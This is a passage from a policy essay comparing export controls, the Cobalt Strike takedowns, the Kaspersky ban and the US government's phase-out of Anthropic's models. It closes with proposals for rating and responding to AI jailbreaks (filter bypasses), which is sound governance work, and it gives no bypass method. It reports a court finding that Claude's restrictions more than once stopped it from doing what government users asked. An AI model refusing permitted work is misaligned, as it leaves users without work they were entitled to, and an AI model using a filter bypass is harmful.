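Supporters thought people were misreading the rule. Access Now, a digital rights group, attributed some of the confusion to many readers assuming that anything matching the definition needed a licence, when only items on the control list did. A Wassenaar Arrangement presentation says that malware samples, bug bounty reports (flaws reported to a company for a reward) and open-source testing tools are not controlled. But its examples of controlled items are a spyware kit for police and software for testing a company's defences. The second is a tool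 for defenders, so the problem critics raised was real.

### The American draft of 2015

The US draft made the problem worse. Hinck reports that BIS wanted to require licences for commercial penetration testing products, which security teams use to try to break into their own systems. BIS also said that potentially any exploit sent abroad, or even to a foreign national, would need a licence. An American company could have needed permission to let a German engineer on its security team see a colleague's work, much as the June 2026 order would have required. The draft had no exception for security research and removed exemptions that many commercial products would otherwise have had.

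BIS published a long set of answers to explain the draft rule, but the Electronic Frontier Foundation, another digital rights group, complained that the answers added to the confusion. The Commerce Department withdrew the rule after what Hinck calls a deluge of opposing comments and criticism from a House committee. The rule never took effect in the United States, so most of the harm American companies described was a prediction.

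Other members had already put the controls into their own law, with real but apparently modest effects. HP withdrew from a hacking contest in Japan in 2015 because of the legal complications. Such contests pay researchers to demonstrate new flaws, which the organisers report to the makers of the affected products. Losing a sponsor probably meant that fewer flaws were reported that year, or that they were reported later. That loss is small compared with stopping an entire security team's work, but it fell wholly on people who were trying to get flaws fixed.

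The United States then had to persuade the other members to change wording it had accepted in 2013. Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker promised in March 2016 to seek to remove the intrusion software controls. That December the other 40 countries refused even to narrow them.

### Exemptions for repair

The members finally agreed on changes in December 2017. Katie Moussouris, who later opposed the June 2026 order, was a technical adviser to the American delegation. The old text covered anything designed to operate or communicate with intrusion software, while the new text covers software specially designed for its "command and control". The new text also exempts software that installs updates with the owner's permission. Most importantly for defenders, the controls on technology no longer apply to vulnerability disclosure or to responding to an attack.

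Both exemptions depend on who receives the information and why. BIS's *EAR ‘cyber rule’ FAQs* define vulnerability disclosure as identifying a flaw, reporting it to the people responsible for repairing it or coordinating the repair, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. These people can be software developers, emergency response teams or bug bounty organisers. The researcher in Boston can now explain the exploit to the maintainer in Berlin without a licence, but could still need one to send the same unpublished explanation to a hobbyist in Beijing who has no part in the repair.

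The US took almost four more years to put the agreement into its own rules. In October 2021, BIS issued a rule with a new licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), which lets companies export controlled tools to most of the world without applying for a licence. BIS's *Information Security Controls* (2022) then postponed the rule's start. The table shows, in simplified form, who needs a licence.

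| Recipient | Most countries | Restricted countries, such as China and Russia | Embargoed countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks, insurers, hospitals and subsidiaries of US companies | No licence | No licence | Licence |
| Other private companies and individuals | No licence | Licence, except for disclosure or responding to an attack | Licence |
| Government bodies and people acting for them | No licence | Licence, with a few exceptions | Licence |

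The list of restricted countries is longer for government recipients than for private ones. The exception also does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the tool on a system without its owner's permission.

The rules still restrict some defenders. A government emergency team in a restricted country generally can't receive a controlled tool without a licence, even to deal with an attack on a hospital. BIS also describes an American expert who plans to train a corporate partner's incident response staff in a restricted country. The expert doesn't need a licence if only the partner's staff attend, but has to apply for one if the partner invites a few government officials or consultants who work for them.

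DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) calls the ACE exception "highly fact-specific" and says this limits its use to a narrow subset of exports. That seems too pessimistic about ordinary sales to companies in Germany or Brazil, which ACE plainly allows. It is more accurate for exports to restricted countries, where the exporter has to find out who the customer works for and what the customer wants to do. A large security company can pay a lawyer to answer those questions, but an independent researcher might decide not to send the tool.

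Many researchers don't need the exception because the rule doesn't cover exploits themselves or anything already published. This protects open-source tools and conference talks, but attackers can read published work as easily as defenders can.

### Did the controls hinder spyware sellers?

There is little evidence that export controls stopped companies from selling surveillance tools to repressive governments. The European Union put intrusion software on its control list in 2015, but Hinck reports that revelations about European companies selling surveillance kits to Middle Eastern dictators continued, and the EU set about revising its rules. Some of those sales may have happened before the controls began, and others may have been legal, so they don't prove that the controls failed. An export control only requires a company to ask permission, which a government can grant if it favors the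 customer.

Wassenaar cannot overrule such a government. Ruohonen and Kimppa (2019), in *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again*, explain that its Cold War predecessor had formal reviews and veto points before a member could export a controlled item, but Wassenaar leaves each decision to the exporting country. A country's economic interests can then affect how strictly it enforces its rules. China and Israel were also outside the arrangement in 2019. Israel's law adopts the Wassenaar lists anyway, according to Hinck. Israel first tried to define intrusion software more strictly, but in 2016 it substantially loosened its licence requirements.

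The controls are still defensible because a spyware company is easier to regulate than an exploit. It has an office, salespeople and a government customer, and as Just Security notes, surveillance software takes a lot of human work and fairly extensive systems to run. A licence requirement lets officials review such a sale before it happens and gives them a law to use against a company that hides it. Access Now argues that the catalogues and manuals of FinFisher and its Italian rival Hacking Team show the kind of product the rules are meant to cover.

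Microsoft shared the goal but wanted the control redefined narrowly, so that it would protect human rights without hindering people who secure software. It expected that the rewrite might take several years.

By 2021 the US government had wider aims, including stopping American companies from "fueling authoritarian practices", a phrase quoted in *Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools* (2021), a law firm's alert. The rule in the Federal Register (2021) also mentions espionage and the disruption of networks. Even if the controls prevented only a few sales to secret police, they might have spared many people, and the prevented sales would go unreported. Records of the licences that governments refused would be better evidence than either side has offered. The known harms of the original wording fell mostly on defenders, and without those records we can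 only guess at its benefits.

### Does export law fit a hosted AI model?

During the June 2026 shutdown, Sherman (2026) pointed out in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control frameworks* that export controls have worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods. Encryption is a good example. The programmer Philip Zimmermann released an email encryption program called PGP in 1991, and foreigners soon had copies, although it was uploaded only to American sites. The Justice Department investigated Zimmermann for three years but couldn't retrieve the copies. In 1994 the government decided that an engineer, Phil Karn, could freely export a book of encryption code but not a disk containing the same code, even though anyone abroad could type in the code from the book.

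A hosted model doesn't have this weakness, because customers never receive a copy. The company can also watch for misuse, whereas a company that ships a disk has to judge the buyer in advance. Restricting a hosted model also leaves no weak parts on other people's computers. Anthropic could loosen Fable's filters from one version to the next, but the owners of hundreds of thousands of servers each had to remove the export-grade ciphers themselves. In practice, a hosted model may be the easiest kind of software that export officials have ever had to control.

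The law is a worse fit, for much the same reason. The Commerce Department had already advised that using software remotely isn't an export, and BIS considered a similar case in its answers on the 2021 rule. It said that a penetration tester who runs software from an American server for an overseas client isn't exporting it, and that export rules "do not control services". The tester operates the software, however, while Anthropic's foreign customers gave the model its instructions themselves, so an official could argue that they are users of a controlled technology and not just clients. But BIS's answer depends on where the software runs, which is the same in both cases.

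A badly written rule is also more dangerous when it applies to hosted models, because they are easy to switch off. The 2015 draft was too broad, but nobody's tools stopped working while companies explained its flaws. Even if it had taken effect, security teams abroad could have kept using the copies they already had. Many critics of the June 2026 order also thought it was too broad, but they had to make their case after the models were withdrawn.

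The Commerce Department had spent years working out how to exempt people who repair security flaws, so BIS already had a better-targeted rule to borrow from. Under that rule, ACE, an American company can send penetration-testing tools to a private hospital in Poland without applying for a licence. Under the June order, the same hospital couldn't use Fable 5 even to fix a bug in its appointment system.

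Copying those exemptions wouldn't have dealt with stolen accounts. An exporter can ask a Polish hospital why it wants a testing kit and keep the answer on file, but a model gets thousands of requests from the hospital's account, and some could come from someone with a stolen password. Anthropic's later Defense Access tier tries to address this by checking customers first and then filtering what they can do. That takes more work than a licence exception, and it's possible only because the model is hosted.

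Restricting access to a hosted model is also less effective once somebody publishes an equivalent. By 1999, foreign encryption was about as good as American encryption, so the export rules kept it from hardly anyone who really wanted it. In June 2026, however, open-weight models still lagged far enough behind hosted ones that an export rule could keep some abilities from attackers for a few months. Once an open model has those abilities, it is in the same position as PGP in 1991, and the rule restricts only those who obey it.

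## The campaign against illegal copies of Cobalt Strike

Cobalt Strike is a program for testing an organisation's defences. Since 2023, companies, courts and police have pursued people who use it without a licence, which is the opposite of an export rule's approach. Paying customers kept the tool, so the campaign is a possible counterexample to the claim that restricting a security tool hurts defenders more than attackers.

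### A tool for imitating intruders

Cobalt Strike is made for red teams to simulate what an intruder does after getting into an organisation's network. The testers put a small program called Beacon on one of the organisation's computers, and Beacon contacts a control server on the internet for instructions. The testers can then run commands, copy files and try to reach other computers, and the organisation learns whether anyone notices. Users can make Beacon's traffic look like an ordinary website's (Recorded Future, *2025 Year in Review*, 2026), which makes the test realistic because real intruders hide too.

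The same features are useful to real intruders. Criminals stole and altered older versions, and these "cracked" copies have circulated on illegal marketplaces since the mid-2010s, according to Britain's National Crime Agency. Legal versions come with training guides and videos, so a criminal needs little skill or money to use a cracked one.

Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) connects cracked copies of Cobalt Strike with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. It links the types of ransomware that gangs used with these copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. The attacks led hospitals to cancel procedures and delay chemotherapy. Cracked copies may not have been used in every attack, but intruders did use them against Ireland's health service and the government of Costa Rica.

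Cobalt Strike is only partly comparable to an AI model that finds software flaws, because it doesn't read source code or help anyone write a patch. A red team that lost access to it would find fewer gaps in an organisation's defences, but the loss wouldn't interrupt work on a patch.

### From vetting buyers to seizing servers

The first restriction was on sales. Fortra, which bought Cobalt Strike in 2020, vets its customers and requires them to comply with usage restrictions and export controls. Vetting can stop a criminal from buying the program but not from copying a stolen version. Fortra also changed newer versions to block the methods criminals used to crack older ones, but this did not affect the cracked copies already in circulation.

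On 31 March 2023, a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group that shares threat information among healthcare organisations, to disrupt the servers behind illegal copies of Cobalt Strike. The three report a control server to its internet provider or to a national emergency response team, and the provider takes it offline. Beacon may still be on the victims' computers, but it can no longer get instructions from that server. One takedown can therefore protect many victims, including some who don't know anyone has broken in.

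The companies' case included copyright claims, because the criminals had altered Fortra's and Microsoft's code. In Health-ISAC's *Microsoft teams up to take legal action against cybercriminals*, the group's security chief, Errol Weiss, predicted that the court-ordered disruption would strain criminals' resources without stopping them, and Microsoft fully expected them to try again.

Police joined the campaign through Operation Morpheus, which the National Crime Agency led and Europol helped to coordinate. In the last week of June 2024, they acted against 690 IP addresses running illegal copies at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. By the end of the week, 593 of the addresses (86%) were offline. The preparation took more than two and a half years, during which companies and police shared almost 1.2 million technical traces of intrusions. Criminals can rent new servers much faster than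 police can prepare such an operation, so a single week of takedowns would have achieved little without continued pressure.

In March 2025, Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* reported that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use had fallen by 80% in two years. The partners had also seized more than 200 malicious domain names. On average, they took illegal copies offline within a week of detection in the United States and within two weeks worldwide.

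### How much did Cobalt Strike use fall?

Fortra's announcement gives the 80% figure without the underlying counts, and the company has an interest in the result. Other firms found smaller declines. Bridewell's *2026 Cyber Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counts 3,944 Cobalt Strike servers in 2025, down from more than 6,000 in 2024, a fall of at least 34%. That decline is uncertain because another part of the report gives a 2025 total above 6,000 too. Recorded Future found that Cobalt Strike's share of the control servers for such tools fell from about two-thirds in 2024 to just over half in 2025, partly because the firm had begun to track more competing tools.

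These figures could all be right, because they measure different things. Fortra counts illegal copies, while the other two firms can't reliably separate criminals' servers from those of lawful testers. According to ITPro, the 80% also refers to copies seen each day, whereas Bridewell counts every server it saw during the year. A gang that needs one server for 60 days adds one to Bridewell's count if nobody interferes. If the partners take down each server after six days and the gang keeps replacing it, the gang adds ten, even though it is having a much harder time.

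Bridewell's figures also suggest that takedowns weren't the only cause of the decline. In 2024, China hosted about 45% of the Cobalt Strike servers Bridewell tracked, or roughly 2,700. In 2025 it hosted 42.3%, or about 1,670. So the number of servers fell by about 38% in China and 31% elsewhere. American courts have little power over Chinese hosting companies, and the National Crime Agency lists no Chinese police force among its partners in Morpheus. If takedowns had caused most of the decline, the number should have fallen more slowly in China than elsewhere.

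Records of real break-ins are better evidence than server counts because they exclude nearly all lawful testing. *M-Trends 2026* (2026), from Google's incident response firm Mandiant, gives the share of the firm's investigations in which Beacon appeared. The last column of the table shows what that share would have been if it had kept falling at the 2022 rate, before the court order.

| Year | Investigations with Beacon | If the 2022 rate of decline had continued |
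|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 28% | |
| 2022 | 15% | |
| 2023 | 10% | 8% |
| 2024 | 5% | 4% |
| 2025 | 2% | 2% |

Beacon's share began falling in 2022, before the order, so the order can't have started the decline. The share fell by almost half in the year before the order, and no faster afterwards. One year is a poor basis for a projection, though, and the decline might have levelled off without the campaign.

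Better detection probably pushed some attackers away from Cobalt Strike. In August 2022, Microsoft's *Looking for the Sliver lining* reported that state-backed hackers and ransomware gangs had begun to use another framework, Sliver, alongside Cobalt Strike or instead of it, to avoid detection. Cobalt Strike was so popular with attackers that defenders had learned to recognise it. This made cracked copies less useful while letting licensed testers keep the tool, although it presumably made their tests easier to spot too.

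### What attackers used instead

Sliver is free and open source, so nobody has to crack it. Bridewell reports that Sliver's share of the servers for such tools rose from about 15% in 2024 to 23.2% in 2025. The share rose mainly because Bridewell's total fell from more than 15,000 servers to 10,272. Sliver itself went from roughly 2,250 servers to 2,381, while Cobalt Strike lost about 2,000, so the higher share doesn't indicate a large migration to Sliver.

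In 2025, at least, attackers didn't replace Cobalt Strike with Sliver one for one. The number of servers for the remaining tools also fell by more than a third. Either intruders were running fewer servers of almost every kind or Bridewell was finding fewer of them, and Bridewell warns that intruders are getting better at hiding them.

The shift to Sliver was clearer in 2026. According to Spamhaus' *Botnet Threat Update January to June 2026* (2026), Sliver rose by 58% in the first half of the year and overtook Cobalt Strike as the most common tool on the malicious control servers that Spamhaus tracks. The total number of those servers fell by 30% over the same period.

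Ransomware gangs also took up AdaptixC2, another publicly available testing framework. In 2025, Mandiant found AdaptixC2's version of Beacon in 5% of ransomware intrusions, making it as common as the Qilin ransomware and less common than only Akira. Bridewell began tracking AdaptixC2 that year and saw an average of more than 90 servers a month from October to December, more than for the older frameworks Havoc or Brute Ratel. Criminals have shared leaked copies of Brute Ratel, a commercial product, as they did with Cobalt Strike.

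Some attackers may not need a framework at all, and courts are unlikely to seize the legitimate tools they can use instead. Mandiant found that ransomware gangs used legitimate tools much more often than malware. Two of the most common were the file archiver RAR, which they use to package stolen data, and a Windows utility that administrators use to look up how a network is organised.

Attackers still use Cobalt Strike. Recorded Future's *H1 2026 Malware and Vulnerability Trends* (2026) ranks it second among malware families by number of distinct samples, with 52,567. These samples contained only 1,250 different server settings, so many were probably repackaged copies of the same set-ups. In a campaign called StrikeShark, one group broke in through any of 13 known flaws, the oldest from 2016, and then used Cobalt Strike's Beacon.

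### Less Cobalt Strike, but not clearly less harm

If a gang switches from Cobalt Strike to Sliver and locks just as many hospitals' files, the hospitals are no better off. The campaign's benefit therefore depends on how many attacks failed, were delayed or did less damage because attackers lacked Cobalt Strike, and nobody seems to have measured that.

General figures on attacks don't show a fall anything like the fall in illegal copies of Cobalt Strike. Mandiant reports that ransomware gangs posted more in 2025 than in 2024 on their leak sites, where they publish data from victims who won't pay. The increase might partly mean that more victims refused. The share of Mandiant's investigations in which intruders tried to make money fell from 35% to 30%, but that share also depends on how many spying and other cases Mandiant investigated. Recorded Future counted 215 flaws that attackers were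 exploiting in the first half of 2026, 34% more than a year earlier. Many things affect these numbers, including AI, so they don't prove that the campaign failed. But given these numbers, it's hard to argue that intrusions fell by anything close to 80%.

Recorded Future's *2024 Malicious Infrastructure Report* (2025) found that police action against other malware also often had only temporary effects. In May 2025, for example, police and Microsoft acted against Lumma, a program that steals passwords. Its operators moved to hosting companies that tolerate crime, and Lumma was still the most common program of its kind that year by Recorded Future's count.

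Still, some victims must have benefited from the Cobalt Strike takedowns. A gang that loses its control server in the middle of an attack may lose access to every computer it controlled through that server. In the ransomware cases that Mandiant investigated in 2025, the median time from break-in to discovery was nine days, or five when the victim learned of the attack from the attackers. A takedown a few days after somebody spots the server could save a victim whose attackers are slow, but it would come too late for many others unless somebody had spotted the server before the break-in.

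The campaign apparently did very little harm to defenders, because licensed testers kept their tool, so even a small setback for attackers could make it worthwhile. A provider could have shut down a lawful tester's server by mistake, but none of the companies or agencies involved has reported a case.

The campaign is therefore a counterexample to the idea that restrictions on dual-use tools must hurt defenders more than attackers. It doesn't contradict the narrower claim about withdrawals, because nobody withdrew Cobalt Strike from the people entitled to use it.

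### Could the same approach work for AI models?

The partners could target criminals this narrowly for two reasons. Fortra knows who its customers are, so the partners could treat any cracked copy as illegal, whatever its user was doing with it. A control server also has to be reachable from the internet for Beacon to contact it, so researchers can scan for such servers and ask providers to remove them.

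Sliver's servers are visible too, but anyone may download the program, so a criminal's copy is as lawful as a tester's. Police can seize a Sliver server only if they have evidence that somebody is using it for a crime. Criminals who switched from Cobalt Strike to Sliver have therefore become somewhat harder to target.

A company that hosts an AI model can cut off criminals more easily than Fortra can. It has a list of accounts, and with vetted access it also knows what some of its customers do. A criminal might use a stolen account much as others use a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike, but the company can close the account at once, without asking a court or a hosting company in another country.

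But an account is much weaker evidence of a legitimate purpose than a Cobalt Strike licence is. Fortra vets everyone who buys its program, whereas the public could use Fable 5 without anyone checking their purpose. Closing accounts also works only against people the company has caught, so a campaign like the one against cracked copies can't prevent misuse before it starts. In June 2026, the government was trying to prevent misuse that, as far as Anthropic knew, hadn't happened yet, so the company had no obvious list of accounts to close.

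Neither condition holds for an open-weight model. Its maker offers the files to everyone, so there are usually no illegal copies. Someone who stole the weights of a closed model would have an illegal copy, but a model on a private computer needn't accept any connection from the internet, so a scan wouldn't find it. If the attacker rents the hardware, the cloud provider has a record of the customer but would have to inspect what the customer is running to know its purpose.

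An attacker who plans an attack with an open-weight model still has to control the victims' computers, often through a server like the ones that Beacon contacts. Police can interrupt the attack by seizing that server, but the attacker keeps the model and can use it to start again.

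## The staged US ban on Kaspersky software

In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned antivirus software from Kaspersky, a Russian company, for every American customer, whereas the campaign against Cobalt Strike did not target paying customers. The department spread the withdrawal over about 100 days so that customers could find a replacement.

The Commerce Department banned Kaspersky's software because it was worried about the supplier. Antivirus software is much less dual-use than an AI model that finds software flaws. Criminals don't need Kaspersky's program to break into anything, so the ban took no tool from them, and they could gain only if it left computers unprotected.

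### Why the Commerce Department banned it

An antivirus program has to inspect almost everything on a computer. It runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, and its maker regularly sends it new code. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024) explains how Russia could abuse this access. Kaspersky must comply with requests from the FSB, Russia's security service, and the company didn't dispute that. The FSB could therefore have Kaspersky copy customers' files, install malicious software or withhold updates from chosen customers. Kaspersky could also help Russian hackers without sending any malicious code, because it often learns early of flaws in other companies' software and can see which computers run that software.

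Most of this is about what Russia could do rather than what it had done. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also put three Kaspersky companies on a trade blacklist for cooperating with Russian military and intelligence authorities, according to its *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024), which gives no examples of that cooperation.

Kaspersky (2024) denied threatening US security and blamed the decision on the geopolitical climate and "theoretical concerns". It had offered to let a trusted third party check its products. BIS replied that such measures wouldn't stop the company from deliberately withholding updates or misusing its access to the kernel. Kaspersky also predicted that the ban would mainly benefit cybercriminals.

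Both sides could be right, because they were talking about different dangers. BIS said the risk didn't depend on how well the software caught viruses. A program can protect a dentist's office from criminals for years and still be dangerous in a conflict with Russia.

### Three dates

BIS announced the ban on 20 June 2024. From 20 July, Kaspersky couldn't sign up new American customers. From the start of 29 September, it couldn't send existing customers updates or run its cloud service for them. That service checks suspicious files against data from other users. Customers could legally keep using the software, but BIS warned that they did so at their own risk. The ban exempted Kaspersky's threat reports, training and advice, so American defenders could still learn from its research.

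The software would keep working after 29 September, but it would become less effective. Antivirus programs recognise much malicious software by its signature, a pattern that identifies a known program. If criminals released new ransomware on 1 October, other antivirus companies could send out a signature for it, but an American copy of Kaspersky wouldn't get one. It might still detect the ransomware by its behaviour, and it would still recognise older viruses, but it would miss more and more new malware over the following months. Kaspersky also couldn't repair flaws in the program itself, which are especially dangerous in software that runs in the kernel.

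According to its *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. Prohibition*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) let updates continue until then because many people and businesses relied on the software and needed time to replace it. The department feared, among other things, that Russia might withhold updates from some American customers, and stopping all updates on 20 June would have left every American customer without them.

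The delay gave Russia another 100 days to misuse the software, but the US government had already tolerated that risk for years. In 2017 it ordered federal agencies to remove Kaspersky. The Justice Department asked for a review of the remaining American sales in August 2021, and Kaspersky received a preliminary decision in October 2023. That decision gave Russia almost a year's warning that it might lose access, so the last 100 days probably added little danger.

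### A million users get a new antivirus

Kaspersky sold its American consumer business to Pango, an American security company. Pango took over about a million users, according to Axios' *Kaspersky offloads U.S. antivirus customers to Pango Group* (2024), and moved them to its own antivirus, UltraAV. SecurityWeek's *Kaspersky, Pango Respond to User Backlash as Transition to UltraAV Nearly Complete* reports that Kaspersky began notifying customers on 5 September and started the switch on 17 September. By then most of the 100 days had passed, and the first customers had 12 days to decide whether they wanted UltraAV.

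Many customers didn't realise that Kaspersky would replace itself automatically, and turned on their computers to find an unfamiliar program in its place. Some hadn't seen the emails, and UltraAV's website said that no action was required but didn't make clear what would happen. Customers could avoid the switch by cancelling their subscription beforehand, but users complained that they couldn't stop it once it had started. Others reported crashes or found that UltraAV came back after they removed it. Pango said that only a small number had trouble uninstalling it.

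Pango defended the automatic switch by arguing that most people pay little attention to their antivirus software, and that many would have ended up unprotected if they had needed to do anything. That is probably right, and it is a reason to provide a default replacement when withdrawing a tool from the public. But Kaspersky and Pango could have made the default much clearer. The switch also illustrated the department's concern, since Kaspersky had just shown that it could put another company's program on up to a million American computers without asking their owners again.

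Business customers had to arrange their own replacements. In Dark Reading's *Kaspersky's US Customers Face Tight Deadline Following Govt. Ban*, one expert advised them to find every copy of the software, list what it did for them and look for alternatives immediately. Finding every copy could be hard, because other companies had built Kaspersky's technology into their own products. Broadcom's *End-of-Sale End-of-Support Information for Kaspersky Antivirus* told customers of one such product that their Kaspersky updates would end on the same timetable.

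### Who missed the deadline

The best evidence of what happened afterwards comes from Bitsight, a company that rates organisations' security. Umbelino and Olcott, in *The Aftermath of the Kaspersky Ban*, used internet traffic to see which organisations were still contacting Kaspersky's update servers. By 30 November, two months after the deadline, only 58% of the American organisations that had used Kaspersky earlier in the year appeared to have stopped. More than 1,000 were still connecting, including 19 government agencies.

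Kaspersky could no longer legally send these organisations updates, so many of them were probably running software two months out of date. The number of poorly protected organisations is uncertain because some of the connections may have come from researchers studying the servers, and some organisations may have had a second antivirus program. The count also leaves out anyone who deleted Kaspersky's software and installed nothing. Umbelino and Olcott didn't measure infections, so their figures can't show whether Kaspersky was right that criminals would benefit.

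Organisations switched even without a legal ban. In Germany, where the government had only warned against the software, use fell by 69% between April and November. Worldwide, the number of organisations contacting the servers fell from nearly 22,000 to about 8,000, or roughly 64%. American organisations were slower to leave than the average, despite the US ban.

One possible reason is that the organisations still using Kaspersky didn't know they had it, or had nobody to remove it. A longer deadline wouldn't help an organisation that never reads the notice. The consumers whose antivirus changed overnight were angrier, but they were less likely to be left without any antivirus.

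### The federal phase-out of Anthropic's products

In February 2026 the US government began removing Anthropic's Claude models from its agencies. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to drop its ban on using it for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced that the Pentagon would label the company a supply-chain risk and told military contractors to stop doing business with it.

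The Pentagon formally made that designation on 3 March. Two or three days later (the courts give different dates), its chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by the start of September.

| | Kaspersky | Anthropic's products in government |
|---|---|---|
| Review before the announcement | Almost three years | No documented risk assessment |
| Announcement | 20 June 2024 | 27 February 2026 |
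| New purchases stop | After 30 days | At once |
| Existing use | Updates end after about 100 days | Ends at once at many civilian agencies, within 180 days at the Pentagon |
| Who had to switch | Customers throughout the United States | Federal agencies and, under Hegseth's order, military contractors |

Many civilian agencies had no phase-out in practice. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the Office of Personnel Management blocked Claude on the day of the president's post. The Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable Claude, and was still telling staff to look for alternatives on the next working day. The National Nuclear Security Administration told its teams to pause work it was funding if they used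 Anthropic's models for it. This pause is a clearer case of interrupted work than any known from the June shutdown, though nobody has said that the work involved fixing software flaws.

Cyber-defence agencies probably lost access too. The Department of Homeland Security told staff to block Anthropic's tools for all its users. The department includes CISA, which helps civilian bodies and companies defend their networks, so CISA's analysts presumably lost Claude. It isn't known what they had been using it for. Anthropic hadn't released Mythos Preview yet, so they didn't lose access to that model.

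The NSA reportedly began using Mythos Preview in April, although it belongs to the department that had just called Anthropic a security risk. So the phase-out didn't prevent the NSA from getting access to a stronger tool. The government was also discussing other uses of Mythos with Anthropic, which suggests some officials thought its value to defenders outweighed the alleged risk.

### What the courts decided

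Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had used two laws. On 26 March, 27 days after the president's post, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government-wide ban and one of the two designations. On 8 April an appeals court in Washington refused to pause the other designation, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026) reports.

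Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had shown no urgent reason to act before hearing its side. The Pentagon's only analysis was a four-page memo dated 2 March, which was after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions. The Pentagon mainly feared that Anthropic might switch Claude off or change it during a military operation. But Anthropic showed that it couldn't reach a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and that the Pentagon tested each new version first. The government later dropped that argument and said the real danger was that Anthropic might tamper with a future version.

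On 25 September the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority noted that Claude's built-in restrictions had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The majority also found that Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to object. So the Pentagon can still exclude Claude under the second law, though it's unclear whether the department finished removing the models by September. *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to do so.

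The US phased out Kaspersky and Claude in opposite orders. The government removed Kaspersky from its own systems first and let the public use it for seven more years. The Pentagon kept Claude the longest, although a saboteur could do the most damage there. The housing finance regulator stopped using it immediately. The Pentagon presumably needed more time because its contractors had built Claude into other products. But if officials had expected sabotage, they would hardly have left the model in military systems for up to six months.

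### Possible danger and present danger

A government can reasonably phase out a suspect supplier when the danger is only potential. Suppose, as an invented figure, that there is a 2% chance each year that Russia will use Kaspersky's software against American customers. Waiting 100 days then adds a risk of about 0.55%. If waiting avoids all the damage of a sudden cut-off, it is worthwhile unless the Russian attack would do more than about 180 times as much damage. A government expecting a war would choose a much higher number than 2%. If it caught Kaspersky sending out malicious updates, it should stop the updates that day, because they would be the means of attack.

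Attackers who are already misusing an AI model do damage every day it stays available. If a sudden withdrawal would harm defenders as much as ten days of that misuse, and notice would spare them all of that harm, then more than ten days' notice would do more harm than good. This assumes the withdrawal would stop the misuse completely. If attackers could switch to other tools and still do 80% of the damage, the withdrawal would prevent only a fifth of it, and up to 50 days' notice would be worthwhile.

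Officials gave no notice in June 2026, although Anthropic knew of no harmful misuse of Fable 5. In that respect the danger was potential, like Kaspersky's, but it could have become real much faster. Russia would have had to decide to use Kaspersky's software against its customers, and would probably have lost its access for good once somebody noticed. A method for bypassing a model's filters can spread to thousands of people in an afternoon, and any of them might use it.

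## How a restriction could be sequenced

Officials need a procedure in place before a bypass is reported, because it could spread within a day. Several published proposals supply parts of one. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, the US think tank CNAS published *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), which recommends that CAISI and the NSA reproduce each reported bypass, try it on other companies' models, rate the danger and match the response to the rating. Anthropic has drafted a scale for the rating. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) call for an independent body to do the rating.

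All three focus on the danger from the bypass and leave out how much repair work a withdrawal would interrupt. The table adds that question and some others, and marks which steps are inferred from the earlier cases.

| Step | Question | Where the idea comes from |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | How dangerous is the bypass? | CNAS and Anthropic |
| 2 | Which repairs would stop? | Inference |
| 3 | What could each side use instead? | CNAS for attackers, inference for defenders |
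| 4 | What is the narrowest measure that works? | CNAS |
| 5 | How much notice should users get? | Inference, partly from the Kaspersky ban |
| 6 | Which defenders stay connected? | Inference from the list of approved organisations in June 2026 |
| 7 | Which disclosure deadlines should move? | Inference |
| 8 | What would end the restriction? | Inference |

The main argument against going through eight steps is that attackers might be using the bypass in the meantime. Officials can shorten the delay by doing much of the work before anything goes wrong. CAISI already tests new models, so it could keep a current list of what each one can do.

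### Rating the bypass

On 30 June, Anthropic announced that it was drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It pointed out that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a bypass. A fuller draft followed at the start of July, and no later version seems to have appeared. The scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity, runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

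The rating adds up scores on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the bypass takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. If Opus 4.8 can find the faulty multiplication in the photo library, a bypass that gets Fable 5 to find it adds nothing.
- Breadth is how many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on. A technique that works on a single flaw scores zero.
- Ease of weaponization is how little work it takes to turn the technique into a running attack.
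- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could learn the technique.

If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the bypass is rated CJS-0. Otherwise, the total score sets a minimum level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. They might raise it if the bypass has exposed a critical new flaw in widely used software, if no fix is possible soon, or if another open bypass makes this one worse.

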